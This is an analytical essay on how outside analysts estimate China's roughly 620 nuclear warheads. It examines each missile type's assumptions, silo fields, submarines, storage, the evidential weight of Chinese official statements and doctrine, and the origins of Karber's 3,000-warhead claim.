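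The DF-26, the desert silos and the launchers not yet in service account for 269 warheads, or 43 per cent of the total. The team had to judge how many of these launchers have warheads assigned to them. For most other systems, it assumed that every launcher does, so the main question is how many warheads each missile carries.

### The evidence for each assumption

For the DF-5B and the DF-41, the team counts the maximum number of warheads it thinks each missile can carry. The Pentagon has said since 2020 that the DF-5B can carry up to five, and its 2023 and 2024 reports appeared to support the team's estimate of up to three for the DF-41. Some DF-41s may carry only one, because a missile with a lighter load flies farther. If every DF-5B and DF-41 had a single warhead, the two types would account for 40 warheads instead of 144.

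The team is more cautious about the DF-31A and the JL-3. American officials have suggested that both could carry several warheads but have not said how many, so the team counts one warhead per missile.

The DF-5C has a single warhead with a yield of several megatons. The Pentagon wrote in 2024 that China was fielding it. Satellite images suggest that China may have finished a handful of its new DF-5 silos. The team counts one warhead for each of five silos, although it isn't sure that they contain missiles.

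The evidence is weakest for the DF-26. Some analysts have said its crews can quickly switch between nuclear and conventional warheads, perhaps even after loading the missile onto its truck. If so, every launcher could fire a nuclear missile, but China would not need a nuclear warhead for each one. Kristensen and colleagues point out that a nuclear mission requires special equipment, software and personnel, which probably not every unit has. The 646 Brigade at Korla, in Xinjiang, reportedly trains for both roles. In September 2025 China paraded a new conventional version, the DF-26D.

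None of this shows that one third is the right share. A year earlier, in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) counted 250 DF-26 launchers and assigned them 100 warheads, or 40 per cent. When the Pentagon raised its launcher count to 300, the team kept the 100 warheads and the share fell to a third. So in practice the team estimates the number of warheads directly, and the share follows from it.

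The share could rise if China makes a smaller nuclear weapon for regional targets. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon wrote that China was probably seeking weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, and it considered the DF-26 and the H-6N's missile well suited to carry them. Korda notes that this was the first time the Pentagon had given a figure for the yield.

For bombers, the team "cautiously" estimates 20 aircraft with up to 20 missiles. Only one air force unit is publicly known to have a nuclear mission, the 106th Brigade at Neixiang in Henan province. The team's 2026 table allows for two missiles per aircraft, up from one in 2025, but the number of warheads is unchanged. The team also used to count a few bombs for older aircraft. It now thinks China has retired them, and the H-6N no longer has a bomb bay.

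The team also assumes that any missile left out of the table carries no nuclear warheads. The Pentagon wrote in its 2022 report that the DF-17, a medium-range missile with a manoeuvring glider, might carry nuclear warheads, but described it only as conventional in later editions, so the team gives it none. The team also counts no nuclear cruise missiles. The Pentagon claimed in 2018 that China had some, and Japan's defence ministry wrote in 2023 that Chinese bombers could carry them, but neither identified the missile.

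### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table shows what happens to the total of 620 if one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

| Changed assumption | New total |
|---|---|
| No warheads for the desert silos | 470 |
| One warhead in each of the 320 desert silos | 790 |
| Three warheads in each of the 320 desert silos | 1,430 |
| No DF-26 has a nuclear role | 520 |
| Every DF-26 launcher has a nuclear warhead | 820 |
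| One warhead on each DF-5B instead of five | 572 |
| One warhead on each DF-41 instead of three | 564 |
| Three warheads on each DF-31A and DF-31AG | 828 |
| Three warheads on each JL-3 | 764 |
| Two missiles on each H-6N | 640 |

The silos affect the total most because there are so many of them. Each additional warhead per silo adds 320 warheads, while a mistake about the DF-5B can lower the total by at most 48.

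The figure of 790 may be slightly too high. The last line of the estimate includes 19 warheads, and China probably made at least some of them for these same silos, so the total would count those warheads twice. If all 19 were for the silos, the total would be 771.

China's plutonium stock, as usually estimated, would provide only about 2 kilograms for each of 1,430 warheads, so China would probably need new plutonium or more uranium to build that many.

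Kristensen and colleagues calculate that China's ICBMs could eventually carry about 600 warheads, with one warhead per silo. The figures in their table give a total of 579. Adding one warhead for each of the 25 DF-5 silos that China has yet to finish would bring the total to 604.

Errors can also cancel out. If the desert silos had no warheads but every DF-26 launcher had one, the total would be 670, close to the published estimate. But the arsenal would be very different, since the DF-26 can reach Guam but not the continental United States.

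### How the silos make up the difference

The team's figures add up to 451 warheads without the desert silos and the launchers not yet in service. That is at least 150 fewer than the Pentagon's count, and the team fills the gap mainly with warheads for the silos. Kristensen and colleagues allow up to 160 silo warheads in their text but use 150 in their table, where they say China has probably produced about half of the warheads it will eventually assign to the silos.

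The 2025 edition shows that other explanations would also fit the Pentagon's total. The team estimated 468 warheads for forces in service, including 30 for the silos, while the Pentagon had reported more than 600. The team's sum would have reached 618 with a nuclear warhead for every DF-26 launcher, or 612 with three warheads on each submarine missile. The team considered the first option excessive for a missile with conventional roles and had no confirmation of the second. Until better information was available, it assumed that the missing 132 warheads were new ones for missiles that had yet to be loaded into the silos.

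This way of closing the gap makes it hard to compare estimates from year to year. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024* (2024), the FAS team estimated about 440 warheads for existing forces and roughly 60 more. The figures were 468 and 132 in 2025, then 601 and 19 in 2026. From 2025 to 2026, warheads assigned to forces in service rose by 133, or 28 per cent, but the total rose by only 20.

Most of the 133 were warheads that the team had already counted. After the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 silos, the team raised its figure for the silos from 30 to 150 and cut its figure for launchers not yet in service by 113. The rest of the increase came from eight more mobile DF-31 launchers and the five DF-5C silos. The main change was in how the team classified the warheads, so someone who looked only at the forces in service would wrongly conclude that China had armed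 many missiles in a year.

The figure of 150 warheads also goes beyond what the Pentagon has claimed about missiles. If China has loaded only slightly more than 100 silos, almost 50 of the warheads don't yet have a missile in a silo, which is possible because China may make warheads faster than it loads missiles.

### The size of Chinese warheads

The number of warheads a missile can carry depends mainly on their weight and width. For many years, outsiders had little information about either. In 2004, Jeffrey Lewis estimated that the warheads China had developed by about 1990 weighed around 500 kilograms. Zhang, the Harvard physicist who estimated China's plutonium stock, has since found evidence that China's newer warheads are much lighter.

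Zhang, in *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, covers the programme from 1955 to 1996 and examines the purpose and technical details of each test. In a review of the book, Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, writes that Zhang reconstructed all 46 tests from open sources. Schneider (2026), in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*, quotes the book's figures for two warheads:

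| Warhead | Weight | Yield | Missile it was developed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| "535" | 210 kilograms | 425 kilotons | DF-31 |
| "5×5" | 95 kilograms | 95 kilotons | DF-41 |

Both use boosting to save weight. A small amount of deuterium and tritium gas, two forms of hydrogen, fuses inside the plutonium core as it explodes. This makes the explosion much more powerful, so the bomb's first stage can be smaller. China tested the 535 in 1992 and developed the 5×5 by 1996. Zhang made up the name "5×5" because he does not know what China calls it.

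By weight alone, a missile built for one 500-kilogram warhead could lift two of the 535 type or five of the 5×5 type. In practice it could carry fewer, because the platform that aims and releases multiple warheads one by one adds weight, and all the warheads have to fit under the nose cone.

Zhang (2025) concludes in *Development of China's Nuclear Warhead Miniaturization and Its Strategic Implications* that more of China's missiles could carry multiple warheads than people had believed. Kristensen and colleagues have adopted his yields, listing 425 kilotons for most of China's newer missiles. They also think the DF-41 and JL-3 could use either warhead, but they have not raised their estimate of the number of warheads per missile.

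China hasn't fielded every weapon it has developed, which is one reason for caution. According to Zhao, Zhang's book describes how Deng Xiaoping and other leaders cancelled two types of battlefield warhead. They also decided not to deploy a neutron bomb, which kills mainly through radiation, after China successfully developed one in 1988. A tested design shows what China can build, but China decides separately how many warheads to put on its missiles.

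The dispute over the DF-31A depends on this difference. In 2023, the head of Strategic Command suggested that the missile could carry multiple warheads. This contradicted the Air Force intelligence centre and the Pentagon's 2022 report, which called the DF-41 China's first road-mobile and silo-based ICBM with multiple warheads. The Air Force centre had listed the number of warheads for the DF-31AG as unknown, even though the Pentagon believes that the DF-31AG carries the same missile as the DF-31A.

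Kristensen and colleagues count only one warhead per DF-31A. They argue that carrying several would shorten the missile's range and require a narrower warhead than those China is known to use. Schneider, a former Pentagon official who wants the United States to resume nuclear testing, thinks Zhang's work answers the second point. To carry several warheads, a DF-31A would need ones as light as the 535 or the 5×5, both of which China had developed by 1996.

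Schneider is right that this makes multiple warheads more plausible, but it does not show that China has put them on the DF-31A. The general's statement was about what the missile can do. Whether the DF-31A carries multiple warheads matters a great deal for estimates of the silos, because the Pentagon believes they hold missiles from the same family. If China put three warheads on every DF-31 type, mobile and in silos, and filled all 320 silos, the total would be 1,638 warheads.

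For the DF-41, Schneider cites much higher numbers, either six warheads of 250 kilograms or ten of 165 kilograms. Ten on each of 28 launchers would raise the DF-41 count from 84 warheads to 280 and the total to 816. He attributes the figures to the Rocket Force in 2017, but his footnote cites the same military forum thread in which a user later argued that the Yumen silos were wind turbines. Without the original Chinese document, the thread is poor evidence for these figures.

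Zhang's history ends in 1996, when China stopped its declared nuclear tests, so it cannot show whether Chinese warheads have become smaller since. Schneider believes they have, and that secret tests helped. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a secret test on 22 June 2020. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban detected two small seismic events near Lop Nur that day but could not determine their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic institute, did not rule out a small natural earthquake.

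Another American official estimated the yield at about 10 tons if the explosion was in hard rock, and more if China had muffled it in a large cavity. China called the accusation groundless, and Kristensen and colleagues note that US officials have not provided further evidence. Even if the test took place, analysts could not tell from the seismic data what kind of warhead China was working on.

### Submarines

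The submarine figure is among the easier ones to check because the launchers are few and large. China has six Type 094 missile submarines, all normally based at Longpo on Hainan Island. The two newest have a more prominent hump on the hull, and some observers thought they might carry 16 missiles each. Satellite images later showed that they have 12 launch tubes each, like the other four, which puts the fleet's total at 72 missiles instead of 80.

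China has been replacing the submarines' older JL-2 missiles, which have a range of about 7,200 kilometres, with JL-3s, which have a range of about 10,000. The JL-3 can reach the north-western United States from China's northern waters but not from the South China Sea.

The sources disagree about when China finished replacing the JL-2 with the JL-3. In November 2022 the commander of the US Pacific Fleet said that the JL-3 had replaced all the deployed JL-2s, but the Pentagon's December 2024 report described the work as still under way. The 2025 edition does not mention missile submarines. Korda explains that the Pentagon had changed the report's format to concentrate on new information, so the omission doesn't mean that its assessment had changed.

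Kristensen and colleagues think China had finished replacing the JL-2 by mid-2026. On 6 July 2026, however, a Chinese submarine fired what they believe was a JL-2 more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, the missile's first test at full range. China could have been using up an old missile, so the test does not prove that the JL-2 is still in regular service. Whether it is does not affect the warhead estimate, because the team counts one warhead per missile for both the JL-2 and its replacement.

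The estimate would be higher if each JL-3 carried more than one warhead. The Air Force intelligence centre wrote in 2020 that the JL-3 could deliver "multiple" warheads, but US intelligence has not explicitly said that China has equipped it with them. A heavier load would reduce the missile's range. Even the JL-3 cannot reach Washington unless the submarine sails past north-eastern Japan, so China has a reason to keep the load light.

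The figure of 72 also assumes that China has made a warhead for every tube, including those on submarines in the shipyard. On 8 March 2026, satellite images showed four of the submarines at Longpo and two at the Bohai shipyard in the north. If China had made warheads only for the four at Longpo, the figure would be 48. China is building more Type 094s, and each will add 12 tubes.

The images from 8 March also show that no missile submarine was at sea that day. In 2022 the Pentagon wrote that China had begun "near-continuous" patrols, which Kristensen and colleagues take to mean that at least one submarine is out from time to time. On several other occasions, images showed only four or five of the six in port. But a missing submarine may be in Longpo's submarine tunnel, which leads into the mountain, rather than at sea. Three times in 2025 and 2026, satellites photographed tugs helping a submarine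 in or out of the tunnel.

Each submarine that carried warheads on patrol would add 12 warheads to the deployed count but none to the stockpile. The Pentagon's term "deterrence patrol" could suggest that the submarines are armed, and some American officials have said in private that they are.

But the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, has historically been reluctant to give them warheads in peacetime. In July 2025 Chinese state television showed a sailor on a missile submarine promising that his unit would fire "without hesitation" if ordered, but this does not show whether the missiles carried warheads. Western officials have said privately that the United States and its allies try to track the submarines as if they were fully armed, which is a sensible precaution whether or not they are.

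### Warheads in storage

The Central Military Commission keeps most of China's warheads in a central underground facility in the Qinling mountains of central China and in smaller regional stores. Base 67, a Rocket Force organisation, manages the central stockpile. Each of the six regional missile commands has a unit that looks after the warheads assigned to its brigades. Each also has transport regiments that can probably move the warheads by road and rail.

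Satellites cannot count the warheads in these places. A 535 warhead weighs about as much as a large motorcycle, so a crew can move it inside an ordinary covered vehicle. Its radiation is far too weak for a satellite to detect, even when the warhead is not under a mountain. Images can show tunnel entrances, fences, guards and traffic, which help analysts identify likely storage sites. But they can't show whether a tunnel holds 20 warheads or 200, and a convoy leaving it might be carrying training dummies.

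Analysts therefore count places for warheads and assume that China has made enough to fill them. China could have fewer, for example if it has postponed making warheads for silos with faulty lids. It could also have more, because the FAS estimate has no line for spare warheads, which a country might keep to replace those under repair or add to missiles in a crisis. The United States deploys only about half of its stockpile, but nobody outside China knows whether China has a comparable reserve.

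Storage also makes it hard to tell how many warheads are ready for use. In its 2024 report, the Pentagon wrote that some Chinese units are at heightened readiness while others keep launchers, missiles and warheads apart. Brigades practise keeping a battalion ready to launch at short notice. They may do this without warheads or with warheads held nearby, and satellite images could not show which.

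The new silo fields may get their own stores. Kristensen and colleagues think this would be logical, and that the stores would need climate control because of the desert heat and dust, which may be a reason to put them underground. At Yumen, workers have been tunnelling since early 2025 into a mountain between the two halves of the field, next to what appears to be its headquarters, and had made two entrances by March 2026. Hami has two underground complexes, one with three entrances and one with five, which China finished in 2022 and 2023.

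If these tunnels are for warheads, crews could fit the warheads to the silo missiles without first moving them on a long, visible journey from the Qinling mountains. According to a study for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, cited by Kristensen and colleagues, brigade personnel would probably do this work at the silo fields, while for other brigades it would probably be done at the regional command level.

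Even inspecting China's missiles would not reveal how many warheads it has in storage. Under New START, American inspectors could count the warheads on selected Russian missiles but had no right to count those in storage.

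## What Chinese statements and military writings reveal about numbers

China publishes a good deal about its nuclear weapons. Its diplomats compare the arsenal with those of other countries, the government issues policy papers and denies foreign reports, and military academies write textbooks on strategy. None of these sources gives a warhead total, so analysts have to infer what they can from the wording.

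A sentence helps them only if China would be more likely to publish it with one size of arsenal than with another. For an analyst who is deciding between 200 and 1,000 warheads, the rule is:

new odds of 1,000 = old odds of 1,000 × (chance of the sentence with 1,000 warheads ÷ chance of the sentence with 200)

If China would be as likely to publish a statement with 200 warheads as with 1,000, the statement doesn't change the odds between the two, however often China repeats it. If China would be five times as likely to publish it with 200, an analyst who began with even odds should end up thinking 200 five times as likely as 1,000.

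### The claim to the smallest arsenal

In April 2004, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said in a fact sheet on nuclear disarmament that, among the nuclear-weapon states, China had carried out the fewest nuclear tests and "possesses the smallest nuclear arsenal". In Arms Control Wonk's *How Many Chinese Nuclear Weapons Redux 3* (2005), Jeffrey Lewis called this the first official public statement on the size of China's arsenal.

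Lewis combined the Chinese statement with the generally accepted figure for the British arsenal, which was fewer than 200 warheads. If China had fewer warheads than Britain, it also had fewer than 200. Lewis already preferred a US Defense Department estimate of about 100, so his range was 100 to 200. Most published estimates at the time were about 400.

The argument works only if both countries were counting the same thing. Kristensen explains in *Nuclear Arms Racing in the Post-Cold War Era* that Britain's figure covered "operationally available warheads". Britain probably had others in reserve. China did not define "arsenal". If it meant every warhead, the upper limit was Britain's whole stockpile, which may have been somewhat above 200. If it meant only warheads assigned to missiles in service, its statement set no limit on the number in storage.

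"Nuclear-weapon states" is also ambiguous. The phrase more naturally refers to the five countries that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), because the ministry used it that way elsewhere in the fact sheet. But Kristensen thought it could also include India and Pakistan. Their arsenals were much smaller than Britain's, so the limit would then be far lower.

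The statement is also useful only if it was true, and the ministry may not have known whether it was. Sha Zukang, then head of the ministry's arms control department, had made the same claim in 2001. On other occasions he discussed only Western estimates and said that he "didn't know personally how many warheads" China had. If the ministry was no better informed, it was repeating foreign guesses. But the claim could not have come from the usual Western estimate of 400 warheads, which would have put China well above Britain.

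Arms Control Wonk's *China's Nuclear Stockpile, Revisited* (2009) cites declassified papers from the 1990s in which US intelligence estimated the total Chinese stockpile at 200 to 250 warheads, including a few bombs for aircraft. An unclassified US assessment from the same period estimated that just over 100 were on missiles. If these figures still held in 2004, China's claim was probably true for its missile warheads but doubtful for its whole stockpile.

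The 2004 sentence was therefore good evidence against 400 warheads but did not help distinguish 180 from 230. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the ministry had a 50 per cent chance of publishing the claim if China had fewer than 200 warheads, and a 10 per cent chance if it had 400. An analyst who had thought 400 twice as likely as a figure below 200 should, after reading the claim, have thought 400 less than half as likely as the lower figure.

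The limit applied only to April 2004 and soon became doubtful. In December 2006 Britain announced that it had cut its operationally available warheads to fewer than 160. In May 2007 its defence minister, Des Browne, told Parliament that Britain had the smallest stockpile of the five recognised nuclear powers. Either the two governments were counting different things or one of the claims was out of date. Kristensen estimated both stockpiles at about 200. He expected China's to grow and Britain's not to, and wrote that China might have to revisit its claim. He also found it odd that each government seemed sure of the other's number while insisting its own had to stay secret.

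By 2022 the limit clearly no longer held for the stockpile as a whole, since the Pentagon counted more than 400 Chinese warheads and Britain's declared ceiling is 260. China could perhaps still make the claim today about warheads mounted on missiles. It may have deployed 34, fewer than the 48 that Britain said in 2007 a single submarine on patrol could carry.

China now describes its arsenal by comparing it with those of other countries. In April 2026 the Chinese Foreign Ministry submitted *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) to the NPT review conference. In the paragraph on restraint, the ministry repeated its old claim about the fewest tests but dropped the one about the smallest arsenal. It later described China's force as "nowhere near that of the United States or Russia". The ministry could probably still write that if China had 1,000 warheads,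 about 27 per cent of the US stockpile. One would expect the ministry to drop the claim about the smallest arsenal if China knew that it had overtaken Britain, but outsiders had already believed this for years.

### The "minimum level"

China's usual statement about the size of its arsenal contains no comparison at all. The following table sets its wording beside outside estimates from about the same time:

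| Date | Chinese document | Level at which China says it keeps its arsenal | Outside estimates of the stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2003 | Statement on disarmament | "Minimum level only for self-defense" | About 100 to 400 |
| 2019 | Defence white paper | "Minimum level required for national security" | Low 200s |
| November 2025 | Arms control white paper | "Minimum level required for national security" | Low 600s |
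| April 2026 | Report to the NPT conference | "Minimum level required for national security" | About 620 |

The earliest of these statements comes from a text reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The nuclear passages of the 2019 white paper largely repeated those of 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump’s Approach to Arms Control* (2019).

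Outside estimates of China's arsenal almost tripled between 2019 and 2025, while the wording of the sentence stayed the same. China has apparently published it both with 200 warheads and with 600, and would probably publish it with 1,000, since nothing in it would become false. The ratio in the rule above is therefore close to 1, and the sentence barely helps analysts choose between these numbers.

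Kristensen and colleagues point out that China has never defined how large a "minimum" force is. For a country that plans to retaliate after an attack, a rough calculation would be:

warheads needed = warheads that must reach their targets ÷ (share that survives the attack × share that gets through missile defences)

Suppose China wants 30 warheads to reach their targets. If half of its warheads survive and 80 per cent of those get through, it needs 75. If only 10 per cent survive and half of those get through, it needs 600. If 10 per cent survive and 30 per cent of those get through, it needs 1,000. These figures are invented, but each arsenal would be the minimum for the same strategy. China has published none of the numbers this calculation requires.

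In the 2026 report, the ministry came close to admitting that the minimum can change. It wrote that China had "continuously assessed challenges in the external security environment" while keeping its force at the minimum. A government that thinks its security has worsened can raise the minimum without changing its policy.

China's promise to stay out of arms races is also vague, because China has not defined an arms race. It can argue that a country with a sixth of America's warheads isn't in one. China's 2004 defence white paper, reproduced in China Daily's *China's National Defense in 2004* (2004), said that China had never taken part in a nuclear arms race and never would. China repeated the promise in 2025, adding that it did not compete in spending, quantity or scale.

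The description of the force as "lean and effective" could likewise fit a wide range of sizes. According to *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015), China used the phrase in its 2006 defence white paper, the first in which it officially described its nuclear strategy. China used the phrase again in 2025 and 2026.

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, published by China's State Council Information Office in November 2025, was the government's first comprehensive statement on the subject since researchers found the silo fields. It lists improvements to China's early warning, command and control, missile penetration, rapid response and survivability. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, takes this as a tacit acknowledgement that China is expanding its arsenal. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills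 Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, writes that the paper will disappoint anyone hoping for an official acknowledgement. Liang's reading is safer for estimating numbers, because a country could make all these improvements without adding a warhead.

China argues in the same paper that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most in practice. It also claims to have the most stable and consistent nuclear policy of any nuclear power. That claim gives its officials a reason to keep the old wording even when the arsenal changes.

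Even when China offers something more concrete, it avoids quantities. Its 2026 report presented the September 2025 parade as an act of transparency and named five missiles shown there, but did not say how many China has of each. The report also described taking diplomats from nearly 20 countries to an abandoned nuclear plant in Chongqing, which was 85 per cent complete when construction stopped. The visit supports China's account of one plant it chose not to complete, but does not reveal how much material the other plants produced.

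### Denials and silence

Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that the Chinese government declined to comment on the silos discovered in 2021, while state media dismissed them as windmills. Officials later denied that China was significantly expanding its nuclear forces and acknowledged only that it was modernising them for "reliability and safety reasons". Zhao finds it hard to see how a larger arsenal would improve safety.

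Chinese officials have also called the Pentagon's annual reports "sensationalized" or "exaggerated". At the NPT conference on 27 April 2026, the Chinese diplomat Xu Feng claimed that China had shown "extreme restraint" in the size of its arsenal, according to *UN-Nuclear Disarmament/Chinese Envoy* (2026) from the state video agency CCTV+.

Words like "significantly" and "exaggerated" are too vague to show how many warheads China has. If the Pentagon counts 600 and China has 500, the Pentagon's figure is exaggerated even though the arsenal has more than doubled since 2020. China would deny a build-up if it still had 200 warheads, but it might also deny one if it had 600, to avoid foreign pressure. Zhao thinks Beijing wants to deflect that pressure and gain time, though it expects American intelligence to notice the growth anyway.

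China has been less willing to contradict specific findings. Kristensen and colleagues note that it has not denied building the silo fields or expanding its mobile ICBM force. This silence is weak evidence of a large arsenal, because China was also secretive when its arsenal was small. A change in the Foreign Ministry's behavior may be stronger evidence. In 2004, when most foreign estimates were probably too high, the ministry published a comparison that pointed to a lower number, but it has not corrected the estimates of the 2020s in this way.

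The officials who issue denials may also be poorly informed, so even a sincere denial may be poor evidence about the number of warheads. In 2019 Fu Cong, who then ran the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, told an international conference that launching missiles on warning of an attack would be incompatible with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Zhao concludes that Fu apparently did not know China was already working towards this capability. Zhao has also found in conversation that senior diplomats are often unaware of military documents that discuss threatening nuclear use in response to conventional attacks.

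### Instructions to the armed forces

Chinese leaders' wording for foreigners stayed the same, but Zhao's 2024 report traces changes in the language they used at home. In December 2012, soon after taking power, Xi Jinping told the Second Artillery, as the Rocket Force was then called, to build a "powerful" missile force, a word earlier leaders had rarely used for this purpose. In 2016 he told the Rocket Force to "expedite the pace of development", and in 2018 he told naval officers that China's sea-based nuclear forces needed to "massively develop".

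In autumn 2020 the Communist Party's proposal for the next five-year plan called for "high-level strategic deterrent" systems. The following March, Xi told military delegates to "accelerate" this work. Excavation in the desert near Yumen had already been under way for a year. In October 2022 Xi set the goal of a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system".

These phrases pass the test better than the "minimum level" does. Xi would be more likely to demand faster development if he wanted a much larger arsenal than if he wanted to keep about 200 warheads. But he might also have demanded it to get better missiles, submarines or conventional weapons. If he was twice as likely to use the word "accelerate" with a large nuclear build-up as without one, an analyst who thought a build-up was 50 per cent likely should have raised that to 67 per cent. The analyst still could not have told from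 the phrase whether China was aiming for 400 warheads or 1,500.

Zhao was also explaining a build-up that satellites had already revealed, so he knew which of Xi's many instructions to look for.

### Military textbooks

Chinese military academies publish books for officers on how the armed forces should fight. The Academy of Military Sciences, which develops military doctrine, and the National Defense University each publish one called *Science of Military Strategy*. Cunningham and Fravel describe the Academy's 2013 edition as authoritative but not an official statement of China's strategy. *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns* (2004), which had a more limited circulation, deals with the missile force.

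These books give only indirect evidence of the arsenal's size. Cunningham and Fravel found only one type of nuclear operation in them, the "nuclear counterstrike campaign", in which China retaliates after a nuclear attack. The books contain no plans for fighting a long nuclear war or for destroying an enemy's nuclear forces first, which would probably require many more warheads. A retaliatory plan fits a small force, but it can also fit a large one, as the calculation above shows.

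Some passages suggest wider purposes. According to Zhao, the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* describes using strategic power in peacetime to "maintain strategic balance with the enemy". The National Defense University's 2020 edition argues that deterrence can "directly achieve political goals". If the arsenal is meant to impress the United States, analysts cannot work out how large it should be from the number of targets and surviving missiles.

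The writings are more useful for understanding alert levels than for estimating warhead numbers. Kristensen and colleagues describe a six-stage launch sequence that other analysts have reconstructed. It starts with day-to-day readiness and continues through three levels of preparation, a preparatory order with the timing of the launch, and a formal order from the Central Military Commission. China officially outlined a simpler version in its 2010 defence white paper, according to NTI's *China Nuclear Overview*, and again in its 2026 report, where it described its normal alert level as "moderate". This supports the view that China mounts few warheads on missiles in peacetime, but it doesn't help estimate the size of the stockpile, because China could follow the same sequence with 200 warheads in storage or with 1,000.

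Chinese military writers also strongly emphasise "survival protection", the measures that keep missiles and crews alive during an attack, and units practise these measures. In a November 2021 exercise, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would hit it in five minutes. Its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. It is unclear from the published account whether the battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles.

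This concern with survival could be consistent with either a growing arsenal or a small one. The more of its missiles China can hide or move in time, the fewer it needs to start with, but it could also compensate for losses by building more. Analysts cannot tell from the textbooks which of these China would choose, and in the 2020s it has done both.

### Why doctrine failed to signal the build-up

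Analysts who expected China's doctrine to keep its arsenal small were right for decades. Fravel and Medeiros (2010), in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, define this doctrine as relying on the fewest weapons that can credibly threaten retaliation. They cite estimates that China had about 75 warheads and some tens of bombs a decade after its first test, perhaps 151 warheads in 1985 (roughly half as many as Britain or France had), and about 120 when they were writing.

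Fravel and Medeiros attribute China's restraint in building nuclear weapons mainly to the beliefs of Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping. Both leaders thought that a few surviving weapons would deter an attack, though neither specified how many had to survive or how much damage they had to do. China also had enough fissile material for a larger arsenal, which suggests that it chose not to build one.

Fravel and Medeiros criticise Lewis for inferring China's beliefs about deterrence from the small size of its force. This matters for estimates of the arsenal because a doctrine inferred from a small force is not independent evidence that the force is small. Fravel and Medeiros avoid this circularity by relying on leaders' writings and military texts.

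China had a small nuclear force before it had a detailed doctrine. By one account, the Chinese military began to work out its nuclear strategy only in the mid-1980s, 20 years after the first test. The early textbooks may therefore have described the arsenal China happened to have.

In 2015 Cunningham and Fravel predicted that China would keep its nuclear strategy and expand its arsenal modestly. They based this on military texts, more than 60 articles from a Chinese journal on foreign armed forces, and interviews with military and civilian experts. Other scholars, reasoning from improvements in American weapons, had expected a larger Chinese force.

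Cunningham and Fravel could not interview the Second Artillery's planners or operators, and the experts they could reach were probably not the decision-makers. Zhao wrote in a 2024 report that shortly before the silo discoveries, senior Chinese experts, some of them military, were still arguing that the existing deterrent was largely credible. Many privately admit that they still do not understand the military reason for the build-up. Zhao thinks Xi has increasingly excluded such experts from nuclear policy. If so, foreign researchers could have understood every Chinese article and still missed the change in policy.

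Zhao's more basic objection, in his 2026 review, is that China kept its arsenal small because it was poor, not because it had a special insight into deterrence. Mao compared competing with the superpowers to "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". On this view, China's restraint was likely to weaken once it could afford more.

Poverty doesn't explain the timing well, though. China had been growing richer for decades before its arsenal began to grow quickly, and it already had enough fissile material for several hundred more warheads. Zhao himself gives Xi's beliefs a central role. That fits Fravel and Medeiros's view that leaders' beliefs determine the size of the arsenal, but it undermines Cunningham and Fravel's 2015 assumption that these beliefs had remained roughly constant from Mao to Xi.

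The growth of the arsenal does not prove that China has abandoned its doctrine. Kristensen and colleagues think China could keep its current strategy even with many new silos and better early warning. Chinese doctrine is compatible with a wide range of arsenals, so analysts cannot use it to confirm the estimate of 620 warheads or to rule out a much higher one.

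## Claims that the arsenal is far larger

The best-known claim that China has many more warheads than usually estimated came from a student project at Georgetown University. In 2011 its leader, Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist, suggested that China could have as many as 3,000 warheads, with tunnels to hide them in. FAS estimated about 240 at the time.

### From tunnels to 3,000 warheads

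The project began after the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan. According to The Fiscal Times' *Georgetown Students Expose China's Nuclear Weapons Secrets*, Chinese media reported that thousands of radiation technicians were rushing to the area, and pictures showed strangely collapsed hills. Karber was advising a Pentagon agency, and the chairman of his committee asked him to investigate.

Over three years, about two dozen students built a searchable database of 1.4 million words on China's missile force and its tunnels. They used satellite images, military journals, blogs and a 400-page Second Artillery manual normally available only to Chinese military personnel. They also watched two television dramas about missile crews, in which the procedures matched the manual.

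In December 2009 a Chinese military newspaper described a tunnel that the Second Artillery was building in the mountains of Hebei province. Hsiao (2009) reports in *China's "Underground Great Wall" and Nuclear Deterrence* that other Chinese media put the length of the whole tunnel network at more than 3,107 miles (5,000 kilometres).

Karber reasoned that China would dig so many tunnels only for a large and growing missile force, and that such a force could have up to 3,000 warheads. But the length of the tunnels doesn't show how many missiles are in them. A 5,000-kilometre network would have one missile every 1.7 kilometres if it held 3,000, and one every 50 kilometres if it held 100.

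Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that long tunnels could even mean China needs fewer warheads, because more of them would survive an attack. A 2011 Carnegie Endowment commentary found it believable that China would build 3,000 miles of tunnels for a small force, and advised Karber to look at US nuclear history in the late 1970s, the period of the MX shell-game plan.

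### Where the figures came from

Karber also needed evidence that China had made enough plutonium and uranium for thousands of warheads. He took it from Chinese blogs, one of which gave a total of 2,350 warheads. In Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011), Jeffrey Lewis describes how he and Kulacki traced the origin of these figures.

The blogs were discussing an essay attributed to a student in Singapore, who had apparently copied it from a 1995 thread on Usenet, an early internet discussion system. There, an anonymous user had made up a list of Chinese nuclear plants after reading a mathematics professor's summary of an article in *The Trend*, a Hong Kong magazine. Karber believed the figure of 2,350 came from a leaked Chinese military document. Kulacki went to Hong Kong and found the original article, which cited no such document.

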